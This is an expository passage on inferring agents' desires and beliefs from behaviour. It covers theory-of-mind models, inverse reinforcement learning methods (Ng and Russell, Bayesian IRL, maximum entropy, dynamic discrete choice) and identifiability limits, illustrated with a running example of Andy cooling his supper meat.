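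ROTE also did best in Partnr, a simulation of household chores in which language models control the agents, although it had to predict only which of 19 tools an agent would use next. Forcing the programs into a rigid scheme of states and transitions made the predictions worse, and Jha and colleagues suggest that older forms of inverse planning might suit such tasks better. The comparison with AutoToM needs some caution because Jha and colleagues ran AutoToM on language models of 8 to 16 billion parameters, not on GPT-4o, and because it was designed to answer questions about minds rather than to forecast movements.

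ROTE predicts long stretches of behaviour faster than the other methods based on language models. Writing the programs takes time, but ROTE can then run them for as many steps as it needs, while the other methods have to generate new text for every prediction. The programs can also work in new surroundings. After watching an agent patrol one room anticlockwise, ROTE could predict its patrol of another room, less accurately than in the first but better than the alternatives.

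A program such as "Blow while the meat steams, then bite" differs from a desire because it predicts what Andy does without specifying what he wants. If someone puts a cold slice on his plate, an observer who knows that Andy wants cool meat can guess that he will take it, but the program has no line about cold slices. Jha and colleagues acknowledge that ROTE predicts only actions, but add that if beliefs are dispositions to act, then predicting an agent's internal decision states is equivalent to inferring its beliefs. The same could be said of desires, if a desire is just a disposition to bring about a state of the world. But that disposition also covers circumstances that haven't come up yet, including ones that the language model left out when it wrote the program.

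### Networks trained on trajectories

A neural network can instead learn from many recorded paths which beginnings tend to lead to which destinations, without using a planner or a program. The usual objection is that the network's internal states have no clear meaning, so it can't be used to predict what the agent would do if the agent's beliefs were different.

Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, tried to overcome this. They simulated pedestrians who visit 24 places of six types, such as places to eat or attend class. Each pedestrian has fixed preferences and may falsely believe that some places are closed. Their network receives ten of a pedestrian's earlier trips, five recent ones, and the beginning of the current trip. It estimates from the past trips what the pedestrian likes and which places he thinks are open. Another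 part of the network then predicts his destination using only these estimates and the current path. A researcher can therefore change an estimated desire or belief by hand and see how the prediction changes.

Doering and colleagues trained the network on 2,040 trips by 15 pedestrians. They compared it with a Bayesian inverse planner that based its priors on how often the pedestrian had visited each place and assumed that pedestrians take close to the shortest route. The table gives the percentage of new trips by the same pedestrians for which each method's first choice was correct.

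| Share of the path seen | Neural network | Inverse planning |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 31.7 | 30.2 |
| 50% | 36.3 | 34.8 |
| 60% | 40.6 | 38.1 |
| 100% | 55.6 | 93.1 |

The network is slightly ahead in the middle of a trip, when past habits are still useful. It falls far behind by the end, partly because it averages over all the steps so far, which gives the pedestrian's final position too little weight. For pedestrians new to the network, its accuracy halfway through a trip was about the same, at 36.1 per cent, but inverse planning reached 40.4 per cent. The simulation also favours inverse planning because the simulated pedestrians walk nearly shortest routes, as the method assumes, while real pedestrians stop to look in shop windows.

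The network was much weaker on beliefs. It correctly classified 76.1 per cent of places as believed open or believed closed, but answering "open" every time would have been right for at least 79 per cent, because no pedestrian thought that more than five of the 24 places were closed. A better measure is the F1 score, which is high only if the network finds most of the false beliefs with few false alarms. The network scored 33.3 per cent. Always answering "open" would score zero, so the network did detect some false beliefs. But a version with no belief component predicted destinations almost as well.

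The separate components are useful because researchers can change them individually. When the researchers replaced a pedestrian's estimated desires with those of someone who wanted food, the predictions shifted towards places to eat. When they marked his actual destination as closed in his estimated beliefs, its predicted probability usually fell. Similar places that were still open should then have become more likely, and they did on average, but not consistently across trips.

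Doering and colleagues could train and check these components because the simulation recorded every pedestrian's true preferences and beliefs. Recordings of real people show only where they went, so a method that learns from such recordings has to infer what people wanted from their movements.

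## Recovering a reward function with inverse reinforcement learning

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of methods that infer what people want from records of what they did. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function, and a machine learns by trial and error which policy earns the most reward. IRL starts from the behaviour and works back to the reward function. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) repeats a definition by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. The observer has measurements of an agent's behaviour in a variety of circumstances and of what the agent could sense, along with a model of the environment. The task is to determine the reward function the agent is optimising.

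In the maze experiments, the observer chose among three lettered goals, but an observer inferring a whole reward function has infinitely many candidates.

Someone who only wanted to copy Andy could learn his policy directly and ignore his rewards. Ramachandran and Amir think the reward function is worth the extra effort because it is usually the shortest description of a task and the easiest to apply in other settings.

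The first two methods below can use the earlier model of Andy's supper, in which blowing cools hot meat with probability 0.8 and waiting cools it with probability 0.2. To keep the arithmetic short, we leave out biting and the effort of blowing, and assume each turn is worth h to Andy if the meat is hot and c if it is cool. The discount factor, usually written γ (gamma), is 0.9, so a reward on the next turn counts 0.9 times as much as the same reward now.

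### Rewards that make the behaviour optimal

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, asked which reward functions would make an observed policy the best one available. Their condition is that for every state s and every alternative action a,

[P(s, observed action) − P(s, a)] × (I − γP)⁻¹ × R ≥ 0.

R lists the reward for each state, P is a matrix of the probabilities of moving between states under the observed policy, and I is the identity matrix. The product (I − γP)⁻¹ × R gives the value of each state, which is the total discounted reward the agent can expect from there on. The bracket compares where the two actions are likely to lead. The inequality therefore requires the observed action to lead to states that are worth at least as much, on average, as those the alternative leads to.

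If Andy always blows on hot meat, the alternative is to wait. Blowing makes cool meat more likely by 0.6 and hot meat less likely by 0.6, so the condition becomes

0.6 × [value of cool meat − value of hot meat] ≥ 0.

The difference between the two values is (c − h) ÷ 0.82, so blowing is optimal whenever c is at least as large as h. Once the meat is cool, blowing and waiting have the same effect, so we can't learn anything from which one Andy chooses.

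Each condition is a linear inequality, so a computer can search for solutions efficiently even when there are many states. But too many reward functions satisfy the conditions. Cool meat could be worth 1 more than hot meat, or 1,000 more. Both could also be worth zero, because then all of Andy's actions would be optimal, including blowing.

Ng and Russell therefore added a rule for choosing among the solutions. It selects the reward function that maximises

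Σ [value of the observed action − value of the next best action] − λ × Σ |R(s)|,

where both sums run over all the states and no reward may exceed a fixed limit in either direction. The first part favours reward functions under which departing from the observed policy would be costly, which excludes the solution with all zeros if any other scores better. The second part is a penalty that favours simple reward functions, in which most states are worth nothing.

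In Andy's case, the first part equals 0.66 × (c − h). If λ is below 0.66, the rule gives cool meat the highest reward the limit allows and hot meat the lowest. If λ is above 0.66, it sets both rewards to zero. Andy's behaviour shows only that he doesn't prefer hot meat. The programmer determines the size of the preference by choosing the limit and the penalty.

The method also has trouble with lapses. Suppose Andy blows on one piece of hot meat and waits for the next to cool. Both actions can be optimal only if c equals h, so an observer who assumes he acts optimally must conclude that he doesn't care about the temperature. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, report a related objection to margin-maximising rules such as Ng and Russell's. These rules treat the observed behaviour as clearly better than every alternative, although people make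 mistakes and care about things the model leaves out.

### A probability for each reward function

Ramachandran and Amir allow for mistakes by using noisy-rational choice, and they keep all the reward functions instead of selecting one. For observations (s₁, a₁), (s₂, a₂) and so on,

P(R | observations) ∝ P(R) × P(a₁ | s₁, R) × P(a₂ | s₂, R) × …

Each probability after P(R) comes from the softmax formula. Multiplying them requires assuming that the agent's policy stays the same throughout. Ramachandran and Amir also assume that the agent is already trying to earn reward and isn't just exploring.

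Suppose the observer considers four possible values of c − h, gives each a prior of 0.25, and sets β to 1. Andy gets four pieces of hot meat. The table shows the results if he blows on all four, and if he blows on three and lets one cool by itself.

| How much more cool meat is worth to him (c − h) | Chance that he blows | Posterior after four breaths | Posterior after three breaths and one wait |
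|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.13 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 0.66 | 0.17 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.96 | 0.77 | 0.17 |

If Andy waits once, the most probable explanation is now a mild preference instead of a strong one, because someone with a strong preference would rarely wait. The wait no longer implies that he is indifferent. The observer can therefore estimate how much Andy wants something from how consistently he pursues it. But the estimate depends on β, because a careless person with strong preferences can behave like a careful person with weak ones.

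The prior can express what the observer knows about the task. Ramachandran and Amir suggest a Gaussian or Laplacian prior, which concentrates probability near zero reward, for tasks where most states probably don't matter. For tasks where the agent is probably heading for a goal, they suggest a prior that makes very low and very high rewards likely. For adventure games, they used a prior that connects the rewards of similar situations because, for example, whether a door is locked hardly matters once the player has the treasure.

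They also proved that Ng and Russell's rule gives the most probable reward function under a Laplacian prior if the agent's policy is optimal and the observer knows all of it. A preference for simple rewards is therefore an assumption about the agent. If Andy cares a little about many things, the rule tends to miss most of them.

With thousands of states, an observer can't list the possible reward functions in a table. Ramachandran and Amir's algorithm, PolicyWalk, takes a sample instead:

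1. Pick a random reward function from a fine grid and find its best policy.
2. Pick a neighbouring reward function on the grid.
3. Check whether the old policy is still the best one. If it isn't, correct it, which usually takes only a few steps.
4. Move to the new reward function if it is more probable than the old one. If it is less probable, move with a probability equal to the ratio between them.
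5. Return to step 2. After many rounds, average the reward functions along the way.

The average is useful even when the posterior has several peaks. Ramachandran and Amir give an example in which an agent keeps choosing an action that may lead to any of three states. A high reward at any one of them would explain its behaviour, so reporting only the most probable reward function would leave out the other two explanations. They also proved that someone acting on the agent's behalf minimises the expected loss by following the best policy for the average reward function.

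To test PolicyWalk, they simulated agents in random environments with 10 to 1,000 states. Some agents had learned by trial and error but stopped short of the best policy, and others looked only a limited number of steps ahead. PolicyWalk's estimates were closer to the true rewards than those from Ng and Russell's algorithm and led to better policies. The test was easy in one respect, because the researchers drew each state's reward independently, as the prior assumed. For people, the rewards of similar situations are usually related.

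PolicyWalk is slow because it repeatedly solves planning problems. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a successor that needs much less computation at each step. It scales better to large numbers of states and also works with continuous states, such as positions in space.

### Matching the features of observed paths

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assign probabilities to whole paths instead of single actions. They describe each path by counting its features, such as miles of motorway or left turns, and the reward for a path is the sum of these counts, each multiplied by a weight. If f stands for the counts and θ (theta) for the weights, then

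P(path) = exp(θ · f) ÷ Z,

where Z is the sum of exp(θ · f) over all possible paths. Paths with equal rewards are equally probable, and better paths are exponentially more so.

Many other formulas would reproduce the average feature counts in the observed behaviour. Ziebart and colleagues chose this one because it has the greatest entropy, so it makes some paths more probable than others only as far as the counts require.

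To find the weights, the algorithm repeatedly adjusts them in the direction of the gradient:

gradient = average feature counts in the observed paths − average feature counts that the model expects.

Suppose Andy drives to the butcher by one of three routes that differ only in having zero, one or two hard left turns. In ten trips, he takes the first route six times, the second three times and the third once, so he averages 0.5 hard left turns per trip. The algorithm starts with a weight of zero on hard left turns, which makes the routes equally likely and gives an expected average of 1. The gradient is 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, so the algorithm lowers the weight. It stops at a weight of −0.83, where the routes have probabilities of 61.6, 26.8 and 11.6 per cent and the expected average is 0.5.

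If the true reward is a weighted sum of these features, a driver who matches Andy's average counts does as well as Andy by Andy's own standards, even if the estimated weights are wrong. But the method depends on the list of features. If Andy takes the route with two turns because it passes his sister's house, and the list doesn't include her house, the algorithm will underestimate how much he minds hard left turns.

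Listing every path through a city would be impractical, so the algorithm works backwards from the destination, adding up the exponentiated rewards of all the ways to continue from each point. These sums give the probability of each turn. The algorithm then works forwards from the start to calculate how often the driver would use each road under the model.

Ziebart and colleagues give an example in which a model that assigns probabilities to single actions makes different predictions from one that assigns them to whole paths. Three equally good paths lead from A to B, but two of them begin with the same move and divide later. An action-based model, like Ramachandran and Amir's, gives each of the two possible first moves a probability of one half. The path that never divides therefore gets one half, and the other two get one quarter each. The maximum-entropy model gives each path one third.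 An observer who used the action-based model would need a different reward function to explain a driver who chose the three paths equally often.

### Taxi routes in Pittsburgh

Ziebart and colleagues tested their method on GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, who covered more than 100,000 miles in 12 weeks. They divided the records into about 13,000 trips, discarded roughly 30 per cent as too short, too circular or too noisy, and used a fifth of the rest to learn the weights. Their model of the road network had over 300,000 states, one for each stretch of road, and 22 features for things like road type, speed, number of lanes and kind of turn.

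The models predicted the routes of 7,403 new trips from their starting points and destinations. The researchers compared their method with a rule that picks the fastest route, a maximum-margin method, and the action model. They used the action model in two ways, to find the most probable route and to find the route with the lowest total cost according to its learned weights.

| Method | Average share of the distance predicted correctly | Trips with at least 90% of the distance correct | Average log probability of the actual route |
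|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.38% | 43.12% | – |
| Maximum margin | 75.29% | 46.56% | – |
| Action model, most probable route | 77.30% | 50.37% | −7.91 |
| Action model, lowest cost | 77.74% | 50.75% | – |
| Maximum entropy | 78.79% | 52.98% | −6.85 |

The drivers evidently cared about more than speed, because every method that learned from their behaviour matched their routes better than the fastest route did. The maximum-entropy method beat the action model by only about one percentage point on distance matched, although the difference was statistically significant. The gap in log probability is larger. If the logarithms are natural, the maximum-entropy model typically gave the driver's actual route nearly three times as much probability as the action model did.

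The learned weights show how the drivers traded off one feature of a route against another. For example, each additional stretch of road counted as much as 1.4 extra seconds of driving, regardless of its length, which made routes with many short roads less attractive. But the researchers learned a single set of weights for all 25 drivers and assumed that the weights didn't depend on the destination. The results therefore describe the drivers as a group, and any one driver might have had quite different preferences.

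The method suits road navigation because a driver's actions have predictable results. When results are uncertain, the 2008 formula predicts that agents will take too many risks. Suppose one action always earns 2, while another earns 4 or nothing with equal chances. Both earn 2 on average, but the formula averages the exponentials of the rewards, and the exponential of 4 is so large that the gamble gets a probability of 79 per cent. An observer using the formula who saw someone choose each action equally often would wrongly infer that the person disliked the gamble. Ziebart and others corrected this in 2010 with a version called maximum causal entropy, which counts the randomness in the agent's choices but not in their results.

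### The same mathematics in economics

Economists had been working on much the same problem since the 1980s under the name dynamic discrete choice. Rust was one of the founders of this field, and Rawat and Rust show that its standard model and maximum causal entropy are nearly identical. Economists write the reward for an action as

r(s, a) + ε(a),

where r is the part the observer is trying to estimate, and ε (epsilon) is a part that the agent knows about but the observer doesn't. The agent always chooses the best action. If the hidden parts vary independently according to what statisticians call an extreme value distribution, his choices look to the observer exactly like the softmax formula.

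In the economists' model, Andy sometimes waits for a good reason that the observer can't see, perhaps because he is in the middle of a sentence, whereas in Ramachandran and Amir's model he waits by mistake. The two models also give different values for his future options. If blowing and waiting are each worth 8 on average, an Andy who will pick the option with the better average can expect 8. With β = 1, the economists' Andy can expect 8 + log 2, or about 8.69, because he will choose whichever suits him better at the time.

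Economists usually want the reward function so that they can predict how people would respond to a change that has never happened. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, which has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars. The tax has varied so little that past data can't show how people would react to a lower one. Gillingham and others (2022) used Danish car owners' behaviour under the existing tax to estimate their preferences, then calculated what they would do under other taxes. They found that a lower tax on new cars combined with a higher tax on petrol could make most citizens better off, raise more revenue from cars and reduce carbon dioxide emissions. A model that only copied the owners' current behaviour couldn't have produced these results, because that behaviour shows only what they do at current prices.

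### Larger models and fewer assumptions

The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of is a 2024 system for Google Maps. It used 110 million trips to fit a reward function with 360 million parameters, compared with 22 features for the Pittsburgh taxis. The function captures how travellers trade traffic and distance against factors such as hills, safety and scenery. Using it to recommend routes improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent worldwide.

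A reward function with 360 million numbers is hard to read as a description of what anyone wants, because its individual numbers lack the obvious meaning of Andy's weight of −0.83. The system can still predict routes well, which is what a map service needs.

The methods described so far also require a model of how actions change the world, and for many kinds of behaviour nobody has one. Kang and others (2025) avoid this with GLADIUS, which uses records of which state followed each action. It trains one neural network to estimate the value Q of an action and another to estimate the expected value EV of the next state. The reward is what remains:

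r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ × EV(s, a).

Rawat and Rust point out that methods like this still assume that people's expectations match what happens. If John keeps buying hamburgers from a stall he wrongly believes is clean, the records will contain the illnesses that followed, and the method will treat them as results he was willing to accept.

Lee, Sudhir and Wang (2026) applied IRL to people who read fiction in instalments. After each chapter, a reader decides whether to go on, and the text of the chapter is part of the state. Their adversarial method trains one neural network to generate choices and another to distinguish those choices from real readers' choices. The second network's score has separate terms for the immediate reward and the value of what comes later, so researchers can extract the reward after training.

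Lee and colleagues needed a reference value to separate the two terms, so they assumed that a reader who stops gets zero reward from then on. They used the results to compare ways of charging readers. Free access to the weaker chapters can increase later sales to readers who are willing to pay a lot, because it helps them reach the better chapters. These conclusions depend on the assumption about stopping. If some readers stop because they have found a better book, stopping is worth more than zero to them, and the method will underestimate how much they like the chapters.

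Separating present from future reward also helps when the agent's own abilities change. Rawat and Rust describe an experiment by Fu and others (2018) with a simulated four-legged ant. When the researchers disabled two of its legs, a policy trained to imitate the original behaviour failed completely, but an ant retrained on the recovered reward function learned a new crawling gait.

### Theory of mind as inverse reinforcement learning

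Psychologists were using similar mathematics to explain how people understand one another. According to Rawat and Rust, Jara-Ettinger (2019) made the connection explicit in *Theory of Mind as Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. He argued that observers have a model of how beliefs and desires produce behaviour, and infer mental states by running it in reverse. The maze and food-truck models of Baker and colleagues work this way, and the comparison between reward and cost in the naïve utility calculus has the same form as a reward function.

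The argument is most convincing for desires. The three IRL methods above take the agent's beliefs as given, but an observer of the hungry student has to infer both his taste in food and his belief about the far parking spot. Theory of mind therefore needs a broader kind of IRL. A later survey, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning as the Algorithmic Basis for Theory of Mind*, sorts methods by whether they help infer desires, beliefs or intentions, and lists far more for desires than for the other two.

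Researchers can also use the same mathematics to infer an agent's beliefs when they know its desires. Rawat and Rust mention a 2025 study of professional tennis players in which the researchers assumed that a server wants only to win the game. With the reward fixed, they could infer what each server believed about his chances if he served in different directions. This worked because the rules of tennis make the goal fairly certain, whereas an observer at supper usually has to guess both the desires and the beliefs.

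Even where IRL reaches the same conclusions as people, it may reach them differently. PolicyWalk may test thousands of reward functions before returning an answer, while people infer a desire almost as soon as they see an action. People might have learned shortcuts that give similar results, such as the rule of thumb in the first maze experiment.

### Andy and the cold plate

Rieger's motivational inference and IRL can reach different conclusions from the same action, such as Andy blowing on the meat. Suppose the observer considers only two possibilities, that Andy wants the meat to cool or that he wants the steam to move. His reward is 2 if he gets what he wants and 0 otherwise, and β is 1. For simplicity, assume blowing always works.

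If Andy can only blow or wait, he blows with probability exp(2) ÷ [exp(2) + exp(0)] = 0.88 whichever of the two wants he has. Seeing him blow therefore doesn't help an observer who uses IRL decide between them, and the observer has to rely on the prior. Rieger's POSTSCAN would propose both wants.

Now put a cold plate next to him. Moving the meat onto it cools the meat without disturbing the steam. The probabilities become:

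| What Andy wants | He blows | He uses the plate | He waits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cool meat | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.06 |
| Moving steam | 0.79 | 0.11 | 0.11 |

If he uses the plate, the evidence favours cool meat by about 4.4 to 1. If he blows anyway, it favours steam by about 1.7 to 1, because someone who wants cool meat would have used the plate about half the time. This evidence is weak, so most observers would still think he wanted cool meat. But if he ignores the plate at five suppers in a row, the evidence for steam grows to about 13 to 1, enough to outweigh a prior of 12 to 1 against it.

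When Andy blows, POSTSCAN generates the same two possible wants whether or not the plate is there, because the plate doesn't change what his breath causes. It does better if he moves the meat to the plate, because this doesn't stir the steam and so POSTSCAN never lists that as something he wanted. Its list might include warming the plate, which is an unlikely want at most suppers but a plausible one if the plate is for a baby. The IRL calculation can't infer that want, because warming the plate wasn't among the wants it started with.

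The effort an action takes also changes what IRL infers from it. If Andy has to fetch the plate from the kitchen, which subtracts 1 from his reward, using it favours cool meat by 5.8 to 1 instead of 4.4 to 1. Ignoring it becomes weaker evidence for steam, at 1.3 to 1, since he may not want to get up. Effort can also reveal how strong a desire is. Suppose Andy can't blow, and fetching the plate subtracts 3 from his reward. If cool meat is worth 2 to him, he fetches the plate 27 per cent of the time, and if it is worth 5, he fetches it 88 per cent of the time. POSTSCAN would infer in either case that he wanted the meat cool, but not how much.

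These numbers depend on a questionable feature of the softmax formula, which counts identical options separately. With ten identical cold plates instead of one, blowing would favour steam by 4.5 to 1, even though ten plates cool one piece of meat no better than one does. An observer can avoid this spurious extra evidence by treating the plates as one option, but only if he notices that they are interchangeable.

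The conclusion that Andy likes steam could also be wrong if he didn't see the plate. He would then have been choosing only between blowing and waiting, and his blowing would again not be evidence for one desire over the other. Or he may not want to wash another plate, and the calculation will count that reluctance as evidence that he likes steam.

The table compares the two methods more generally.

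| | Motivational inference | Inverse reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Input | A single action, with rules about what actions cause | A series of states and actions, with a model of the environment or records of what followed each action |
| Where the possible wants come from | The predicted results of the action | The states or features to which the observer lets the reward function give a value |
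| Options the agent passed up | Ignored | Compared with the option he chose |
| Cost of the action | Ignored, unless a result is bad enough to make wanting it abnormal | Subtracted from what the action gains |
| Strength of the desire | Not estimated, since STRENGTH measures only belief in a conclusion | Estimated from the costs the agent accepts and how consistently he chooses, for an assumed β |
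| Output | A list of separate wants | One reward function, or a probability for each of many |
| Typical error | Treating a side effect as something the agent wanted | Explaining a missing want or a false belief by changing the value of something on the list |

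## What behaviour alone cannot reveal

Andy ignored the cold plate at five suppers, which made steam a likely explanation of his blowing, but some questions about what he wants would stay open however many suppers the observer watched. A reward function is identifiable if unlimited behavioural data would single it out, and reward functions generally aren't identifiable. How much this matters depends on what the observer can take for granted about how Andy plans, what he believes and what is going on around him.

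### Many rewards, one policy

Ng and Russell found that a reward of zero for everything fits any behaviour. Non-zero rewards are also ambiguous. Adding a constant to every reward, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, changes neither the best policy nor which outcomes Andy prefers. But an observer dividing the last slice between Andy and his brother can't tell from their separate choices who wants it more, because those choices don't put their rewards on a common scale.

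Potential shaping alters the reward function far more and still leaves the policy alone. Give each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for every move from s to s′. If Andy passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the additions come to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first term in each bracket cancels the second term in the next. Because γ is below 1, the last remaining term shrinks to zero, and the sum is −Φ(s₀). Andy can't change the state he starts in, so every course of action gains or loses the same amount, and the same one remains best.

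Suppose Andy gets a reward of 1 for every turn that his meat is cool, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. Shaping this reward with a potential of 10 for cool meat and 0 for hot meat changes it to 9 when hot meat cools, −9 when cool meat heats up, and 0 when the meat stays the same. An Andy who enjoys having cool meat acts the same as one who enjoys the moment when it cools. Ng and others proved in 1999 that this kind of shaping preserves the best policies in every environment, so an observer who confuses the two Andys will still predict his actions correctly in a new environment.

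This protection disappears if the observer attaches the rewards to actions instead of changes of state. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out exactly which rewards then fit. They assume that the agent chooses by the softmax formula and that the observer knows his policy perfectly, along with β, γ and the chances of moving between states. The observer can then pick any number v(s) whatever for the value of each state, and exactly one reward function goes with that choice:

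r(s, a) = (1/β) × log P(a | s) + v(s) − γ × (average v of the states that a may lead to).

With n states and k actions, there are n × k rewards to find. The policy supplies only n × (k − 1) independent numbers, since the probabilities in each state add up to 1. That leaves n numbers free, one value v for each state. Setting every v to zero gives an agent that considers only the present turn and whose reward for each action is the logarithm of how often it takes that action in that state. This reward fits any softmax agent perfectly, but it only restates the agent's behaviour without explaining it.

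Suppose that in Andy's kitchen, hot meat cools with probability 0.8 if he blows on it and 0.2 if he waits, as before. He blows on hot meat 60 per cent of the time and, once it is cool, blows or waits with equal probability. With two states and two actions, this behaviour leaves two numbers in the reward function free. One only adds a constant to all the rewards, but the other changes the rewards relative to one another. The table gives three of the reward functions that fit, with β = 1, γ = 0.9 and the reward for waiting beside hot meat set to zero. In the last column, he has moved to a table by an open window, where the meat cools with probability 0.8 whether he blows or not.

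| | Reward for blowing on hot meat | Reward for each turn with cool meat | Blows in the kitchen | Blows by the window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Andy likes blowing | 0.84 | 0 | 60% | 70% |
| Andy likes cool meat | 0 | 0.43 | 60% | 50% |
| Andy likes cool meat and finds blowing tiring | −1 | 0.95 | 60% | 27% |

An observer could not distinguish these versions of Andy by watching him eat supper in the kitchen, no matter how many suppers they saw. At the window, blowing on the meat makes no difference to it, so whether he blows depends only on how he feels about blowing itself.

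### What a second environment adds

Cao and colleagues proved that this works in general. An observer who sees the agent pursue the same rewards in two sufficiently different environments can recover those rewards up to a constant. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that two environments are too similar if one potential in the first and another in the second could turn the true reward into the same false one. For example, if the second environment changes only how fast Andy's soup cools, and the soup has no connection with the meat, all three explanations of his blowing remain possible.

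Changing how much the future counts can also distinguish between reward functions. An Andy who cared only about the present turn would choose by the immediate rewards, so the three would again blow 70, 50 and 27 per cent of the time, even in the same kitchen. Cao and colleagues proved that two known discount factors are enough, and *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) considers the related case of two experts who share a reward function and an environment but discount the future differently. Rawat and Rust cite a 2024 result showing that observing experts with different planning horizons can identify the discount factors as well as the rewards.

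An observer with only one environment can still get a unique answer by assuming part of the reward function. Economists often assume that they know the reward for one action, called the anchor action, in every state, and the policy then determines the rest. Rawat and Rust warn that this assumption is "far from innocuous". In Andy's kitchen, for example, the observer might assume that waiting is worth nothing to him, whether the meat is hot or cool. Only the first row of the table meets that condition, so the observer would conclude that Andy likes blowing and doesn't care about cool meat at all. If Andy actually belonged in the second row, the model would still fit his behaviour in the kitchen perfectly but give the wrong prediction at the window.

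Rawat and Rust cite economists who found that some predictions about new circumstances are the same for every reward function that fits the data. Someone can make those predictions without knowing which reward function is the true one.

All these results depend on the agent sometimes making mistakes. Cao and colleagues point out that if Andy always took the best action, many different rewards would explain his behaviour, such as any positive number for the action he takes and zero for the others. But mistakes help the observer only if they follow a known formula, and people's often don't.

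### When the agent may plan badly

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, separate a person's reward function from the planner that turns it into a policy. The planner includes the person's skill, laziness, forgetfulness and bias. An observer sees only the policy and has to infer both the reward function and the planner from it. Their first theorem is that any reward function can produce any policy, given a suitable planner. They prove this in one line, by choosing a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces that policy.

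They describe three planners that would explain everything Andy does:

| Planner | Reward function that goes with it | How well Andy does by that reward |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever Andy does, 0 for anything else | Perfectly |
| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever Andy does, 0 for anything else | As badly as possible |
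| Indifferent: does what Andy does, whatever the reward | 0 for everything | Perfectly, since nothing could be better |

The sensible explanation is that Andy wants cool meat and plans tolerably well. He would also behave this way if he wanted hot meat and planned equally well to get the opposite of what he wanted. For a single choice, the softmax formula gives the same result in both cases, because changing the sign of both β and the values leaves exp(β × value) unchanged. Every method in the earlier sections that used the formula assumed that β was positive.

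A second environment can't remove this ambiguity. Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer already knows what Andy would do in every situation, and all these explanations still fit. Suppose an observer starts by thinking the sensible Andy is 99 times as probable as the mirror image. Both hypotheses predict his actions equally well, so after ten thousand suppers the odds are still 99 to 1.

Someone who wants to help Andy with his supper has to choose between the two explanations, because the meat should be cooled if one is right and heated if the other is. In physics, such a choice might not matter. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a forum post that builds on Armstrong and Mindermann's paper, compares general relativity with a rival theory that makes exactly the same predictions, and points out that we could use either one.

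Armstrong and Mindermann measure the risk by regret, the difference between the best possible total reward and what the helper's policy would achieve. They use an earlier result by Everitt and others to show that, whatever the helper does, there is some reward function under which his regret is at least half the maximum possible. In a single choice between two dishes, each worth between −1 and 1, a helper who picks one could lose as much as 2. If he tosses a coin, his expected loss can't exceed 1, but without further assumptions he can't guarantee a smaller one.

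### Why simplicity does not help

When many theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this preference doesn't rule out the theory that Andy spends his life efficiently defeating his own purposes. They measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that generates it.

1. Any planner and reward function together determine the policy, by simply running one on the other. A program for the pair therefore can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy.
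2. Each pair in the table takes only a few more lines than the policy. "1 for whatever Andy does" needs a description of what Andy does and almost nothing else. These pairs are therefore close to the minimum.
3. A sensible pair contains more information than the policy, because it also has to classify each of Andy's choices as a success or a mistake, and by how much.

Their example for the third step is anchoring, in which irrelevant numbers influence people's judgements. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible account of those people would have to specify how much each of them really wanted the chocolate, but their behaviour doesn't determine that.

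This third step is a conjecture, and the evidence for it is indirect. Armstrong and Mindermann cite studies in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour differently, and in which people disagreed about the rational answer to a problem and sometimes changed their minds after hearing an argument. Such disagreements would be surprising if sensible judgements about rationality followed from behaviour by a short rule. Complexity also depends on the programming language, and a contrived language could make the sensible pair the shortest. The argument therefore covers only languages that are not contrived in this way.

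The mirror image is a smaller problem than the pairs in the table. A standard simplicity prior halves an explanation's probability for each extra bit in its program. If the two minus signs add ten bits, the sensible Andy starts about 1,000 times as probable as his mirror image. But if describing all his biases takes thousands of bits, the same prior makes the pairs in the table enormously more probable than either version of Andy.

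### Assumptions that settle the matter

People nevertheless judge one another's wants and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they did not get from observing behaviour. They call these normative assumptions, meaning beliefs about which reward functions are likely and what counts as roughly rational. An observer who assumes that people rarely want to burn their tongues, and rarely work against their own wants at every meal, has ruled out the strange versions of Andy before watching him eat. Such assumptions can still be reasonable, but the theorem implies that watching more suppers could never justify them.

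Asking Andy what he wants does not avoid such assumptions, because his answer is also behaviour. An anti-rational Andy would say "I want the meat cooler" precisely because he wanted the meat hot. Taking people at their word is itself a normative assumption, though usually a good one. Armstrong and Mindermann add that people's reports about their own values can change with the order of the questions.

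Another proposal is to treat apparent mistakes as sensible uses of limited time and brainpower. Andy may bite too soon because checking every mouthful isn't worth the trouble. This could explain many biases without a separate list of human failings, but Armstrong and Mindermann think it would be extremely hard to carry out. They also object that it assumes people roughly aim for evolutionary fitness, which they don't.

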